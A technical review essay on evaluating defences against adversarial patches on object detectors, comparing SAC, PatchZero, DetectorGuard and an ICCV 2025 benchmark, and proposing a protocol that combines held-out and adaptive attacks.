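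Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because a black square hides whatever lies beneath it. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) measured this loss for a similar defence by giving it the exact location of each patch. Faster R-CNN's AP50 on PASCAL VOC still fell from 76.4 to 68.8 with patches of 120 × 120 pixels. Some of SAC's losses must have the same cause. With 100 × 100 patches on COCO, its scores were 5.0 points below the clean score under PGD, 5.5 under MI-FGSM and 4.9 under DPatch. These similar losses would make sense if SAC found most patches in all three tests and covering them lowered the score by about the same amount each time.

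### How new were the two attacks?

MI-FGSM and masked PGD solve the same problem and differ only in how they choose each step. On the undefended Faster R-CNN, their COCO scores are within 0.6 points of each other at every patch size, which is roughly the variation between test rounds. On SSD, momentum has a small but consistent advantage of 0.7 to 1.0 points.

A segmenter responds to how patches look, and patches that do equal damage may look different. As described earlier, MI-FGSM patches looked more conspicuous than PGD patches. That should make them easier to find, so the change of optimiser may have helped SAC.

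DPatch was a weaker attack than PGD. At 100 × 100 pixels, it left the undefended Faster R-CNN with 29.1 mAP, twice as much as PGD did. Xu and colleagues also found masked PGD stronger than task-specific attacks, which they say include DPatch and Lee and Kolter's version of it. If a defence is trained on a strong attack, testing it on a weaker one is an easy test unless the weaker attack produces a very different kind of patch.

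This DPatch almost certainly used a different update or different labels from PGD, although its learning rate and number of iterations equal PGD's step size and number of steps. If it had moved each pixel by the sign of its gradient and raised the loss on the true labels, it would have been the same as masked PGD, and the undefended detector should have scored about 14.4 instead of 29.1.

If DPatch followed the raw gradient, a pixel with a steady derivative of 0.1 would move by only 0.001 per step, or 0.2 over the whole run. The result would be an unfinished patch with much the same goal as the training attack. If DPatch used its false labels, it instead optimised the patch to be the only detection, which is a new goal. Only the second case would test whether SAC generalises beyond the attack it trained on.

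### Moving further from the training attack

Other tests change more than the optimiser. The table orders them roughly by how far the held-out patches are from those used in training:

| What is new | Defence | Training patches | Held-out patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimiser | SAC | PGD | MI-FGSM |
| Optimiser | PatchZero | Masked PGD | Masked AutoPGD |
| Size | SAC | Saved patches of 100 × 100 pixels | 50 to 125 pixels |
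| Visibility | SAC | Any valid pixel value | Limited changes |
| Shape | SAC and PatchZero | Squares | Circles, diamonds, octagons and others |
| Goal | PatchZero | Masked PGD or AutoPGD | Masked Carlini-Wagner |
| Kind of image | Adversarially trained Faster R-CNN | Digital patches | Photographs of printed patches |

PatchZero also finds and covers patches. It uses a segmenter to label every pixel, then extends the resulting mask by a few pixels and fills it with the dataset's average colour. It makes no assumption about the patch's size or shape.

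Xu and colleagues train PatchZero's segmenter in two stages. It first trains on patches that attack only the downstream classifier or detector. Once it starts to find these reliably, training switches to patches that attack the segmenter and the downstream model together, with new patches generated at every step. Starting with the joint attack would work badly because an untrained segmenter gives the attacker almost random gradients.

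On PASCAL VOC, masked PGD cut the undefended Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 76.4 to 10.9. With PatchZero, AP50 was 66.1 when the attack targeted only the detector and 60.0 when it targeted both the detector and the defence. An adversarially trained detector scored 31.9. PatchZero was trained on the same kind of attack, so these figures are a baseline for the held-out tests.

The PatchZero paper tested the defence across attacks on an ImageNet classifier, using patches generated without accounting for the defence. The attacks included AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and uses a modified objective. Under AutoPGD, the classifier's accuracy was 80.18% when PatchZero had been trained on PGD patches, 81.13% when it had been trained on AutoPGD patches, and 9.40% without a defence. Under PGD, accuracy was 81.07% after either kind of training.

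This agrees with SAC's results for MI-FGSM. Two attacks with similar objectives but different search methods are nearly interchangeable for training a patch finder, at least when the attacker ignores the defence.

### Other patch sizes

Liu and colleagues saved only 100 × 100 pixel patches for training, but tested SAC on patches from 50 to 125 pixels on a side. The change in size was only partly new to SAC, because its shape-completion step used a list of possible sizes that included every size tested.

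Some evidence suggests that SAC works best at the patch size it trained on. On COCO, enlarging the patch from 75 to 100 pixels a side covers another 4,375 pixels, yet the score under PGD rose slightly, from 43.6 to 44.0. Enlarging it from 100 to 125 covers another 5,625 pixels, and the score fell by 4.8 points. If the patch lowered the score only by hiding objects, we would expect two drops of similar size. On xView, the score fell steadily as the patch grew.

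A patch size far outside SAC's list would be a harder test. Suppose the patch measures 200 × 200 pixels and the segmenter marks it perfectly. The largest square on the list has a side of 125 pixels, so it differs from the marked area by at least 24,375 pixels. That is 156% of the square's own area, while γ never exceeds 99%. Shape completion would therefore return an empty mask and treat the image as clean.

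### Other shapes

A second version of SAC avoids this problem by masking everything the segmenter marked, as well as the squares from shape completion. Liu and colleagues tested it against circular, elliptical, rectangular, diamond-shaped and triangular patches with the same number of pixels as the square ones.

Squares can cover some of these shapes quite well. A circle with an area of 10,000 pixels differs from the best-fitting 100 × 100 square by about 1,800 pixels, or 18%. That square passes the test at γ = 0.37, and so do enough neighbouring squares to cover the entire circle. For a square patch rotated by 45°, the difference is 34%, which also passes, but the patch's four tips remain uncovered, so the segmenter has to find those itself.

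According to the paper's text, SAC was robust to all five shapes on both datasets, but the caption of the results chart names only rectangles, circles and ellipses. The segmenter was trained only on squares, so it must have learned to recognise a patch's texture and not just its outline.

PatchZero provides a more precise result for new shapes. Xu and colleagues trained a version of the defence on square patches and tested it on Dynamic APRICOT, which contains diamonds, octagons and rectangles. Masked PGD reduced the undefended Faster R-CNN from 27.33 mAP to 0, while PatchZero kept it at 20.67. They report no score for square patches on the same images, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining 6.7-point loss comes from the unfamiliar shapes and how much from hidden objects.

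A defence that makes no assumption about a patch's shape has to detect every patch pixel individually, and the ones it misses can do harm. On a set of aerial photographs, PatchZero's segmenter found 99.8% of patch pixels when the AutoPGD attack did not account for the defence and 98.8% when it did. The patches covered 9% of each 256 × 256 pixel image, so the average number of missed pixels per image rose from about 12 to about 71. The classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.4%.

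Xu and colleagues attribute part of the damage to uncovered pixels at the border. The segmenter could also have missed much more in a few images, which the average would not show. SAC's shape completion helps here because it covers the whole square even if the segmenter misses some of the edge.

### Patches that are harder to see

SAC was trained on patches whose pixels could take any value. To test less visible patches, Liu and colleagues limited how much each pixel could differ from the original image, with limits from 0.1 to the full range of 1. SAC did worse at small limits, which they attribute to the patches becoming imperceptible, but it still did much better than no defence.

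That decline is a reason for caution about the main results, because a perfect attack would never get weaker as its budget grows. If SAC scores lower against faint patches, the full-range attack must have missed more damaging patches within its budget.

The faint patches also had less favourable step sizes, as described earlier, so a better search might have found stronger patches. The scores of around 44 on COCO are therefore not a lower limit on SAC's performance against an attacker with unlimited pixel values, even though the attack was designed with knowledge of the defence.

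Liu and colleagues suggest training SAC with smaller budgets if faint patches are a concern. Because a faint patch leaves much of the original image intact, they propose reconstructing the area it covers instead of blacking it out.

### A different goal

PatchZero's cross-attack tests on ImageNet included a third method, the Carlini-Wagner attack. It searches for a small change that makes a wrong class outscore the right one by a chosen margin, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps. The figures below are the classifier's accuracy, and its accuracy on clean images was 81.62%:

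| Defence | Masked PGD | Masked AutoPGD | Masked Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.35% | 9.40% | 49.57% |
| PatchZero trained on PGD | 81.07% | 80.18% | 71.67% |
| PatchZero trained on AutoPGD | 81.07% | 81.13% | 66.97% |
| PatchZero trained on Carlini-Wagner | 80.71% | 80.72% | 77.41% |
| Exact patch location known | 81.42% | 81.34% | 81.37% |

Carlini-Wagner did the least damage to the undefended classifier but was the hardest attack for PatchZero to defend against. After training on AutoPGD, PatchZero scored 14.4 points below what it could have achieved with the exact patch location. The undefended classifier scored 31.8 points below that same level, so almost half of the damage remained. Xu and colleagues describe the losses on unfamiliar attacks as small, which is true for the two versions of PGD but not for Carlini-Wagner.

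Transfer in the other direction was almost perfect, with PatchZero trained on Carlini-Wagner patches scoring within 0.5 points of the best result on both PGD attacks. Xu and colleagues think this is because PGD and AutoPGD patches have high pixel values and stand out from natural images, while Carlini-Wagner patches are more subtle. A segmenter that can find subtle patches should also find obvious ones, but one trained on obvious patches may miss subtle ones.

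If they are right, the choice of held-out attack can determine the test's result. A defence trained on subtle patches will probably generalise well to conspicuous ones. SAC was trained on PGD patches, and the held-out MI-FGSM and DPatch patches looked more conspicuous. Training on MI-FGSM and holding out PGD would show whether SAC also generalises in the harder direction, from conspicuous patches to subtle ones.

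PatchZero's evidence is also limited because it comes from a classifier rather than an object detector, and the patches covered only 2% of each image. In the paper's main experiments, PGD could change pixels by the full range, while AutoPGD could change them by only 0.3. If the cross-attack tests used the same settings, the attacks differed in perturbation budget as well as in method.

The attacker's goal matters for detectors as well. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, a YOLOv3 trained on an attack that changes labels did much worse against one that disrupts its internal features. That detector had to resist the attacker's changes itself, whereas SAC and PatchZero try to remove them. Removal should depend less on the goal, because covering a patch with a black square eliminates it equally well whether it hides people or creates false buses. The goal still affects how the patch looks,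 and therefore whether the segmenter finds it.

### Printed and natural-looking patches

APRICOT's photographs of printed patches differ more from digital PGD patches than the patches in any of the tests above. SAC reduced the attacks' success rate on these photographs from 7.97% to 2.17%, but Liu and colleagues had trained a new, larger segmenter on 742 APRICOT photographs and used another 131 to choose the best version. The result therefore doesn't measure how well a segmenter trained only on digital patches handles printed ones.

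The 138 test photographs showed six patches that the segmenter had never seen, while the training and validation photographs showed the other 54. But all the patches came from the same collection and had targeted the same three detectors. The result is evidence that SAC can learn to find printed patches from photographs of other printed patches. It is little evidence of how well the original segmenter would have found them.

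One of the other defences was tested on an attack it was not trained on. Faster R-CNN was adversarially trained on digital patches on COCO and then tested against printed ones, which succeeded 8.7% of the time. That was 12 successful attacks, compared with 11 when there was no defence, so the training had no measurable effect. Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference between the datasets is to blame, but the training had also helped only a little against digital patches, so little protection against printed ones could be expected even if the datasets had matched.

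Local gradients smoothing, a simple filter that needs no training, did better. It smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and it reduced the success rate of the printed patches to 5.07%, or 7 of 138 photographs. However, these patches were not designed to account for the filter. Against digital attacks that did account for it, the filter had barely improved on the undefended detector.

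Natural-looking patches, such as the dog pictures and camouflage clothes described earlier, could be even harder to defend against. Xu and colleagues base PatchZero on the observation that adversarial patches tend to have much stronger textures than natural images. In a milder case, PatchZero has already missed a patch whose texture resembled the background.

Even with self adversarial training, SAC's segmenter may never have trained on a patch that looks like a real object. PGD may choose any pixels that hide the patch from the segmenter, including those of a realistic dog, but 200 gradient steps are unlikely to produce one. Liu and colleagues found that attacks on the full system produced more structured noise, and Xu and colleagues saw a similar change in their patches for detectors, though both were still visibly noise.

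## What can a test on a held-out attack not show?

SAC did well against MI-FGSM and DPatch, two attacks that its developers had kept out of its training. But a real attacker can study SAC and use any patch that works, so SAC's security depends on the most damaging patch that any method can produce.

Let r(P) be the detector's score on an image with patch P once the defence has done its work. The score that matters for security is

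R = min r(P) over all permitted patches P

A test with attack number k tries only the patch Pₖ that this attack produces. Since Pₖ is one of the permitted patches,

R ≤ r(Pₖ)

A test can therefore only give an upper bound on R. A low score proves that the defence is weak, because the tester has a patch that beats it, but a high score doesn't rule out a more damaging patch. Adding more attacks lowers the bound only if one of them does more damage than those already tested.

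The term "held-out" comes from ordinary machine learning, where developers set some images aside to measure accuracy. This works because future images will, on average, resemble the test images. But attackers have no reason to use attacks that resemble the tester's, and they look for whatever the tester missed.

### Unseen and adaptive attacks

An attack can be unseen, adaptive, both or neither. The table sorts SAC's tests on Faster R-CNN by both properties, with mAP on COCO for patches of 100 × 100 pixels:

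| | Attack ignores SAC | Attack takes account of SAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method used in training | PGD: 45.0 | PGD: 44.0 |
| Method not used in training | No test | MI-FGSM: 43.5, DPatch: 44.1 |

Liu and colleagues left one cell empty because they considered adaptive attacks stronger and used only those after the first comparison. This is reasonable for any one attack method, since an attacker who knows about SAC can always ignore it. But an attack that ignores SAC and is very different from the training patches could still do more damage than an adaptive attack that resembles them.

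For most of the other defences they tested, it mattered a great deal whether PGD took account of the defence. These are the mAP scores for the same detector, dataset and patch size:

| Defence | Clean images | Attack ignores the defence | Attack takes account of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
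| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression seemed to recover 22.8 points when the attacker ignored it, but it recovered only 3.6 when the attacker accounted for it. Adversarial training ranked last among the defences when attackers ignored them, but second, behind SAC, when attackers accounted for them. Its score is the same in both columns because it adds no processing step before the detector, so an ordinary white-box attack already covers the whole system.

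SAC lost only one point. Either it is hard to evade or the adaptive attack was weak, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Why can a defence without useful gradients look strong?

PGD, MI-FGSM and DPatch all need to know how a small change to a pixel affects the loss. Some defences block this information without removing the weakness. Let z = d(x) be the image after the defence d has processed it. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

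∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂x

If the last factor is zero, so is the whole gradient, however vulnerable the detector may be.

JPEG compression has this effect because it rounds numbers. Suppose it rounds 3.4 to 3. Raising the value to 3.45 still gives 3, so the derivative is zero and doesn't indicate whether the attack should raise or lower the value. But raising it to 3.5 gives 4, which may be enough to fool the detector.

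SAC's threshold of 0.5 has the same effect. If the segmenter gives a pixel a 0.7 probability of belonging to a patch, a small change in that probability leaves the pixel masked, and its colour has no direct effect on the detector. If the mask covers the entire patch, the exact gradient is zero for every patch pixel and PGD can't update the patch.

Evaluators get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence to get the detector's output, but compute the gradient using a similar function that has a useful derivative. A JPEG image looks much like the original, so Liu and colleagues treated compression as leaving the image unchanged, which makes ∂z/∂x equal to 1. For thresholds they used the straight-through estimator, which also replaces a derivative of 0 with 1. If uncovering a pixel would raise the detector's loss, the attack can now follow the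 estimated gradient to lower the segmenter's probability for that pixel. After enough steps, the probability may fall from 0.7 to below 0.5, which uncovers the pixel.

An approximate gradient can also point the wrong way, so evaluators should try several. Liu and colleagues tried three attacks on SAC's shape completion:

- The simplest used straight-through estimates at the thresholds but none for the search over γ, the tolerance that decides which squares SAC masks.
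- Another also approximated the search over γ. It covered more of the defence but did less damage with most of the settings tried. With SAC's final settings the difference was small. On 200 xView validation images, mAP was between 0.2 points lower and 1.1 points higher than under the simplest attack, depending on the patch size.
- The last replaced a sum inside shape completion with a smooth version of a maximum. It was weaker as well, probably because the attack was then optimising against a slightly different defence.

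They reported results for the simplest attack because it was the strongest overall. But this attack has no gradient for the search over γ, so it can't deliberately make the search stop too early. A patch could do that by getting the segmenter to mark only a quarter of it. The score of 44.0 comes from the strongest of only three attacks, and a fourth might have lowered it.

### Patches that SAC misses

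In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the kind of test that is missing from SAC's table. They retrained SAC on patches from AdvPatch and AdvTexture, then tested it on known and unknown attacks that were not designed to evade it. SAC only had to recognise which images contained a patch. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.828 for known attacks and 0.037 for unknown ones. Since SAC raised very few false alarms, a score of 0.037 means it found only about 100 of the 5,355 images with unknown attacks.

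SAC also missed new patches from an attack method it had been trained on. On YOLOv2, it scored 0.952 against digital AdvPatch images and 0.000 against printed ones. When Feng and colleagues used AdvPatch to make a separate patch for each of 100 images, SAC scored 0.347.

The retrained segmenter seems to have memorised a few patterns. AdvPatch normally makes one universal patch for each detector, so the patches in the retraining images probably varied little. The original SAC was trained on 50,000 images from an attack that makes a new patch for each image. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against narrow training data than against SAC's design. Feng and colleagues were also comparing SAC with their own defence, so they had little reason to make SAC perform as well as it could.

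### The ICCV 2025 benchmark

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, published at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025, compares 11 defences under the same conditions. Its 13 attack methods and 11 detectors produced 94 patches. The team pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from Inria and COCO, making 94,000 images. Some patches hide people from the detector, and others make it detect people who aren't there.

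The main comparison covers nine defences that come without a formal guarantee. It uses patches that hide people and were made without regard to the defences. The scores are AP50 for people, first as an average over all tests and then for the worst combination of attack and detector:

| Defence | How it works | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 30.74 | – |
| NutNet | Uses a generative model to find areas unlike clean images | 76.53 | 55.79 |
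| PAD | Segments patches with a large general-purpose model | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | Runs a detector trained to find patches | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| Local gradients smoothing | Smooths areas of sharp contrast | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Ad-YOLO | Adds "patch" to the detector's classes | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | Segments patches and completes their shape | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | Removes areas with unusually high entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 |
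| Zmask | Masks areas that over-activate the detector's features | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | Locates and removes patches with a diffusion model | 56.23 | 11.98 |

The top three have almost the same average but differ by up to 15 points in the worst case. SAC came sixth, behind local gradients smoothing, which SAC had easily beaten in its own developers' tests. SAC was the fastest of the nine, while PAD took about 30 seconds per image.

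Even the worst case in the table depends on which attacks the team included. In a later experiment, SAC scored 4.17 against AdvCloak, a pattern for clothing. That is far below the 20.62 in the table, so the main comparison can't have included this result.

### Natural-looking patches and the right metric

Patches that look like ordinary pictures got past most of the defences. In this part of the benchmark, the AP50 scores were:

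| Patch | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 52.37 | 68.36 | 74.36 | 72.32 |
| AdvTexture | 44.41 | 58.75 | 72.78 | 68.20 | 80.16 |
| GAN patch | 73.48 | 73.47 | 83.15 | 81.26 | 80.50 |
| Diffusion patch | 71.23 | 71.42 | 84.59 | 74.01 | 81.32 |

SAC made almost no difference to the scores for the GAN and diffusion patches. To explain this, the benchmark team points to the FID scores discussed earlier, which suggest that natural-looking patches come from a different distribution from the patches that defences usually train on. Researchers had often blamed such failures on natural-looking patches lacking high frequencies (fine, sharp detail), but the team found little difference in frequency between these patches and the others.

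A patch that evades a defence does not necessarily do the most damage. The natural-looking patches were weak attacks even without a defence, and each of the four defences had its lowest score against AdvPatch or AdvTexture. An attacker facing SAC would still do more damage with a conspicuous AdvPatch, which left the detector with a score of 52.37, than with a GAN patch that SAC overlooked.

The table also shows why testers shouldn't judge a defence by how accurately it locates patches. Against AdvPatch, NAPGuard's masks had an IoU of 65% with the true patches and NutNet's only 21%, yet the two defences' AP50 scores were two points apart. Covering part of a patch may be enough to break its pattern, and even a mask that covers the patch exactly still hides part of the person. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* recommends judging defences by the average precision of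 the attacked object, which agreed well with the attack success rate. This agreement is unsurprising because both measures come from the detector's output, but that output is also what users care about.

### More varied training patches

To test the explanation based on distributions, the team retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on part of the new dataset. AP50 rose by 15.09 points on average. This figure covers seven attacks, two of which, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, were not in the retraining data:

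| Defence | Average gain on five known attacks | AdvCloak (held out) | AdvTshirt (held out) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 12.9 | 4.17 → 71.29 | 34.27 → 64.47 |
| Ad-YOLO | 6.6 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 8.19 → 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 9.4 | 52.21 → 73.16 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

The largest gains came on the held-out attacks, which had more room for improvement. SAC's 67-point gain against AdvCloak greatly raises the average, which would be 12.5 without it. Ad-YOLO's score after retraining is still very low, at 22.36, so varied patches don't help every defence equally.

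### Attacks on the benchmarked defences

The benchmark team then designed attacks that took account of each defence, and most defences did much worse. They describe SAC as "easily bypassed", while PAD remained robust. NutNet, the best defence in the main comparison, declined more than DIFFender, which had the lowest average there. The team got past local gradients smoothing by rewarding smooth patches in the attack's loss. The same approach failed against Jedi and Zmask, because a patch without high entropy or strong feature activations also does less harm to the detector.

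The results for SAC conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who measured a loss of only one point. The benchmark uses universal patches placed on people, while Liu and colleagues made a new patch for each image and put it at a random location. Patches made for single images should be stronger, all else being equal, so the search in SAC's own tests probably missed some effective patches. The difference in location could also explain part of the gap.

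PAD's good result should also be interpreted cautiously. The team attributes it to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to optimise. DIFFender's random noise makes the gradient change from run to run. Both properties make an effective patch harder to compute, but neither proves that no such patch exists. An evaluator can average gradients over many runs of a random defence, just as Lee and Kolter averaged over random positions and angles. A better attack on PAD might use a simpler segmentation model to estimate the gradient. The explanation for Jedi's and Zmask's resistance is more convincing because it doesn't depend on gradients being hard for the attacker to find.

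### A guarantee that covers every patch

*CertMask* (2025) notes that defences tested only against particular attacks often fail against stronger or adaptive ones. A certified defence, such as the one it proposes, comes with a proof that covers every permitted patch, so its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks were tested.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) was the first such defence for object detectors against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where objects are. If the second network finds an object where the detector reports no box, the system raises an alert. Otherwise it returns the detector's boxes unchanged.

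The proof is possible because each feature in the second network depends on only 33 × 33 pixels. A patch of p pixels on a side can affect at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where r is the width of the area each feature depends on and s is the distance between neighbouring features. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, that is 8 features. The whole map measures 48 × 48, so the patch can reach at most 64 of its 2,304 features.

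DetectorGuard also sets negative evidence for an object to zero, so an attacker can at worst reduce the evidence from the affected features to zero. Suppose four features contribute 5, 4, 6 and 3 to the evidence for a dog, and the patch can reach the first and third. At least 4 + 3 = 7 remains, whatever the patch looks like. If the threshold is 6, that location will still count as part of an object.

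Xiang and Mittal repeat this calculation for every possible patch location. If enough such locations always remain to form a cluster, they certify the object, which means that DetectorGuard will either detect part of it or raise an alert. The guarantee applies even if the attacker knows the entire defence. These are the shares of objects they could certify with Faster R-CNN as the ordinary detector:

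| Dataset | Patch far from the object | Patch close to the object | Patch on the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PASCAL VOC | 25.7% | 19.4% | 8.0% |
| COCO | 10.7% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 31.6% | 11.0% | 2.1% |

Most objects therefore have no guarantee, especially if someone wears or holds the patch. An uncertified object may still be hard to hide, but the proof doesn't rule out an attack that hides it. Large objects are certified more often, and Xiang and Mittal could certify about 60% of dogs on PASCAL VOC with a patch close by.

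The guarantee assumes a single 32 × 32-pixel patch, in a 416 × 416-pixel image for VOC and COCO. It doesn't cover wrong labels or false objects. The defense also counts as successful if it only raises an alert, so the guarantee is of little use in a system that has to keep working during an attack. A car might respond to an alert by handing control to its driver, but an attacker might only want to cause that interruption.

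DetectorGuard lowered clean AP by less than one point. With Faster R-CNN, it gave false alerts on 0.9% to 2.9% of clean images. The second network roughly doubles the running time on one graphics card, but both networks can run at once on two cards.

Feng and colleagues measured a much higher false alert rate of 15.5%. The rate depends on the detector's confidence threshold, because a strict threshold removes more boxes and leaves more objects that only the second network has found. Different images and detectors may also have contributed to the higher rate.

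In the benchmark's test with a single patch from the T-SEA attack, Faster R-CNN scored 70.63 with DetectorGuard and 86.12 with NutNet. NutNet is the better choice against that patch, but its score does not guarantee that it will perform as well against a different one.

Newer methods can certify more cases. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to inputs that the undefended model labels wrongly, which earlier methods couldn't certify. *CertMask* builds a set of masks guaranteed to cover any patch of a known size, and leaves unknown sizes to future work. According to *IPG* (2025), a comprehensive defence against patches "remains an elusive goal".

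### What are held-out tests good for?

Held-out tests take much less time than adaptive ones. Feng and colleagues propose a defence that adds a small "canary" patch, such as a zebra, next to a suspected hidden object. If the detector fails to recognise the zebra, the system reports an attack. Attackers who knew about the canary got past a version of the defence with one fixed canary in 338 of 488 images, but making the patches took 381 hours, or about 47 minutes per image. Checking a finished image for a patch takes about a tenth of a second.

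Running an attack for longer doesn't necessarily show whether a defence works, either. When the defence chose at random from three canaries in two positions, no attack succeeded in 906 hours. But an attack apparently counted as a success only if its patch worked against all six combinations, so a patch that beat five would count as a failure even though it would escape detection five times in six.

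Results on a fixed set of images are also easier to compare, because everyone can test on the same 94,000. The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the skill and patience of its designer, who is often the developer of the defence and so has little incentive to break it.

Held-out tests are most useful for exposing a defence that has learned only one attack. The retrained SAC failed on images made without taking it into account, so nobody needed to spend weeks on an adaptive attack to find the problem. A defence that fails a quick test can go back to its developers before anyone starts on the slower ones.

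### A test protocol

A thorough test of a patch defence could combine both kinds of attack as follows:

1. Fix the rules before testing. They should state the size, number and permitted locations of the patches, what counts as a successful attack, and what the attacker knows. The defence's settings must not change after this point.
2. Measure accuracy and false alerts on clean images, then add a random patch as a control.
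3. Run held-out attacks that produce clearly different patches, for example masked PGD, AdvPatch, a diffusion patch, AdvTexture and some printed patches. MI-FGSM adds little if PGD is already on the list.
4. Repeat the digital attacks against the whole defended system. Try several gradient approximations, average over the defence's random choices, and include an attack that uses no gradients.
5. Check that each attack has converged, using larger budgets, more steps and restarts.
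6. For each image, keep the result of the most damaging attack.

The sixth step can change the outcome completely. Suppose there are four images with one person in each. Attack A hides the people in the first two images and attack B hides those in the other two. Tested separately, each attack leaves half of the people visible. An attacker who picks the better attack for each image hides all four. In general, if s(i,k) is the detector's score on image i under attack k,

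average over i of minₖ s(i,k) ≤ minₖ of the average over i of s(i,k)

Scoring each image under its most damaging attack works directly for measures such as the share of people detected. mAP is computed from a ranking of the boxes from all images together, so it can't be scored image by image. Instead, the tester can choose the attack that hides the most objects in each image, pool the attacked images and compute mAP once. For a printed patch, the right figure is the lowest score that any single patch produces across all the images, because an attacker can't change the patch from one image to the next.

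If the defence is certified, the tester should also report the certified share, using the same rules and definition of success. The true robustness lies between the lower bound given by the proof and the upper bound given by the attacks.
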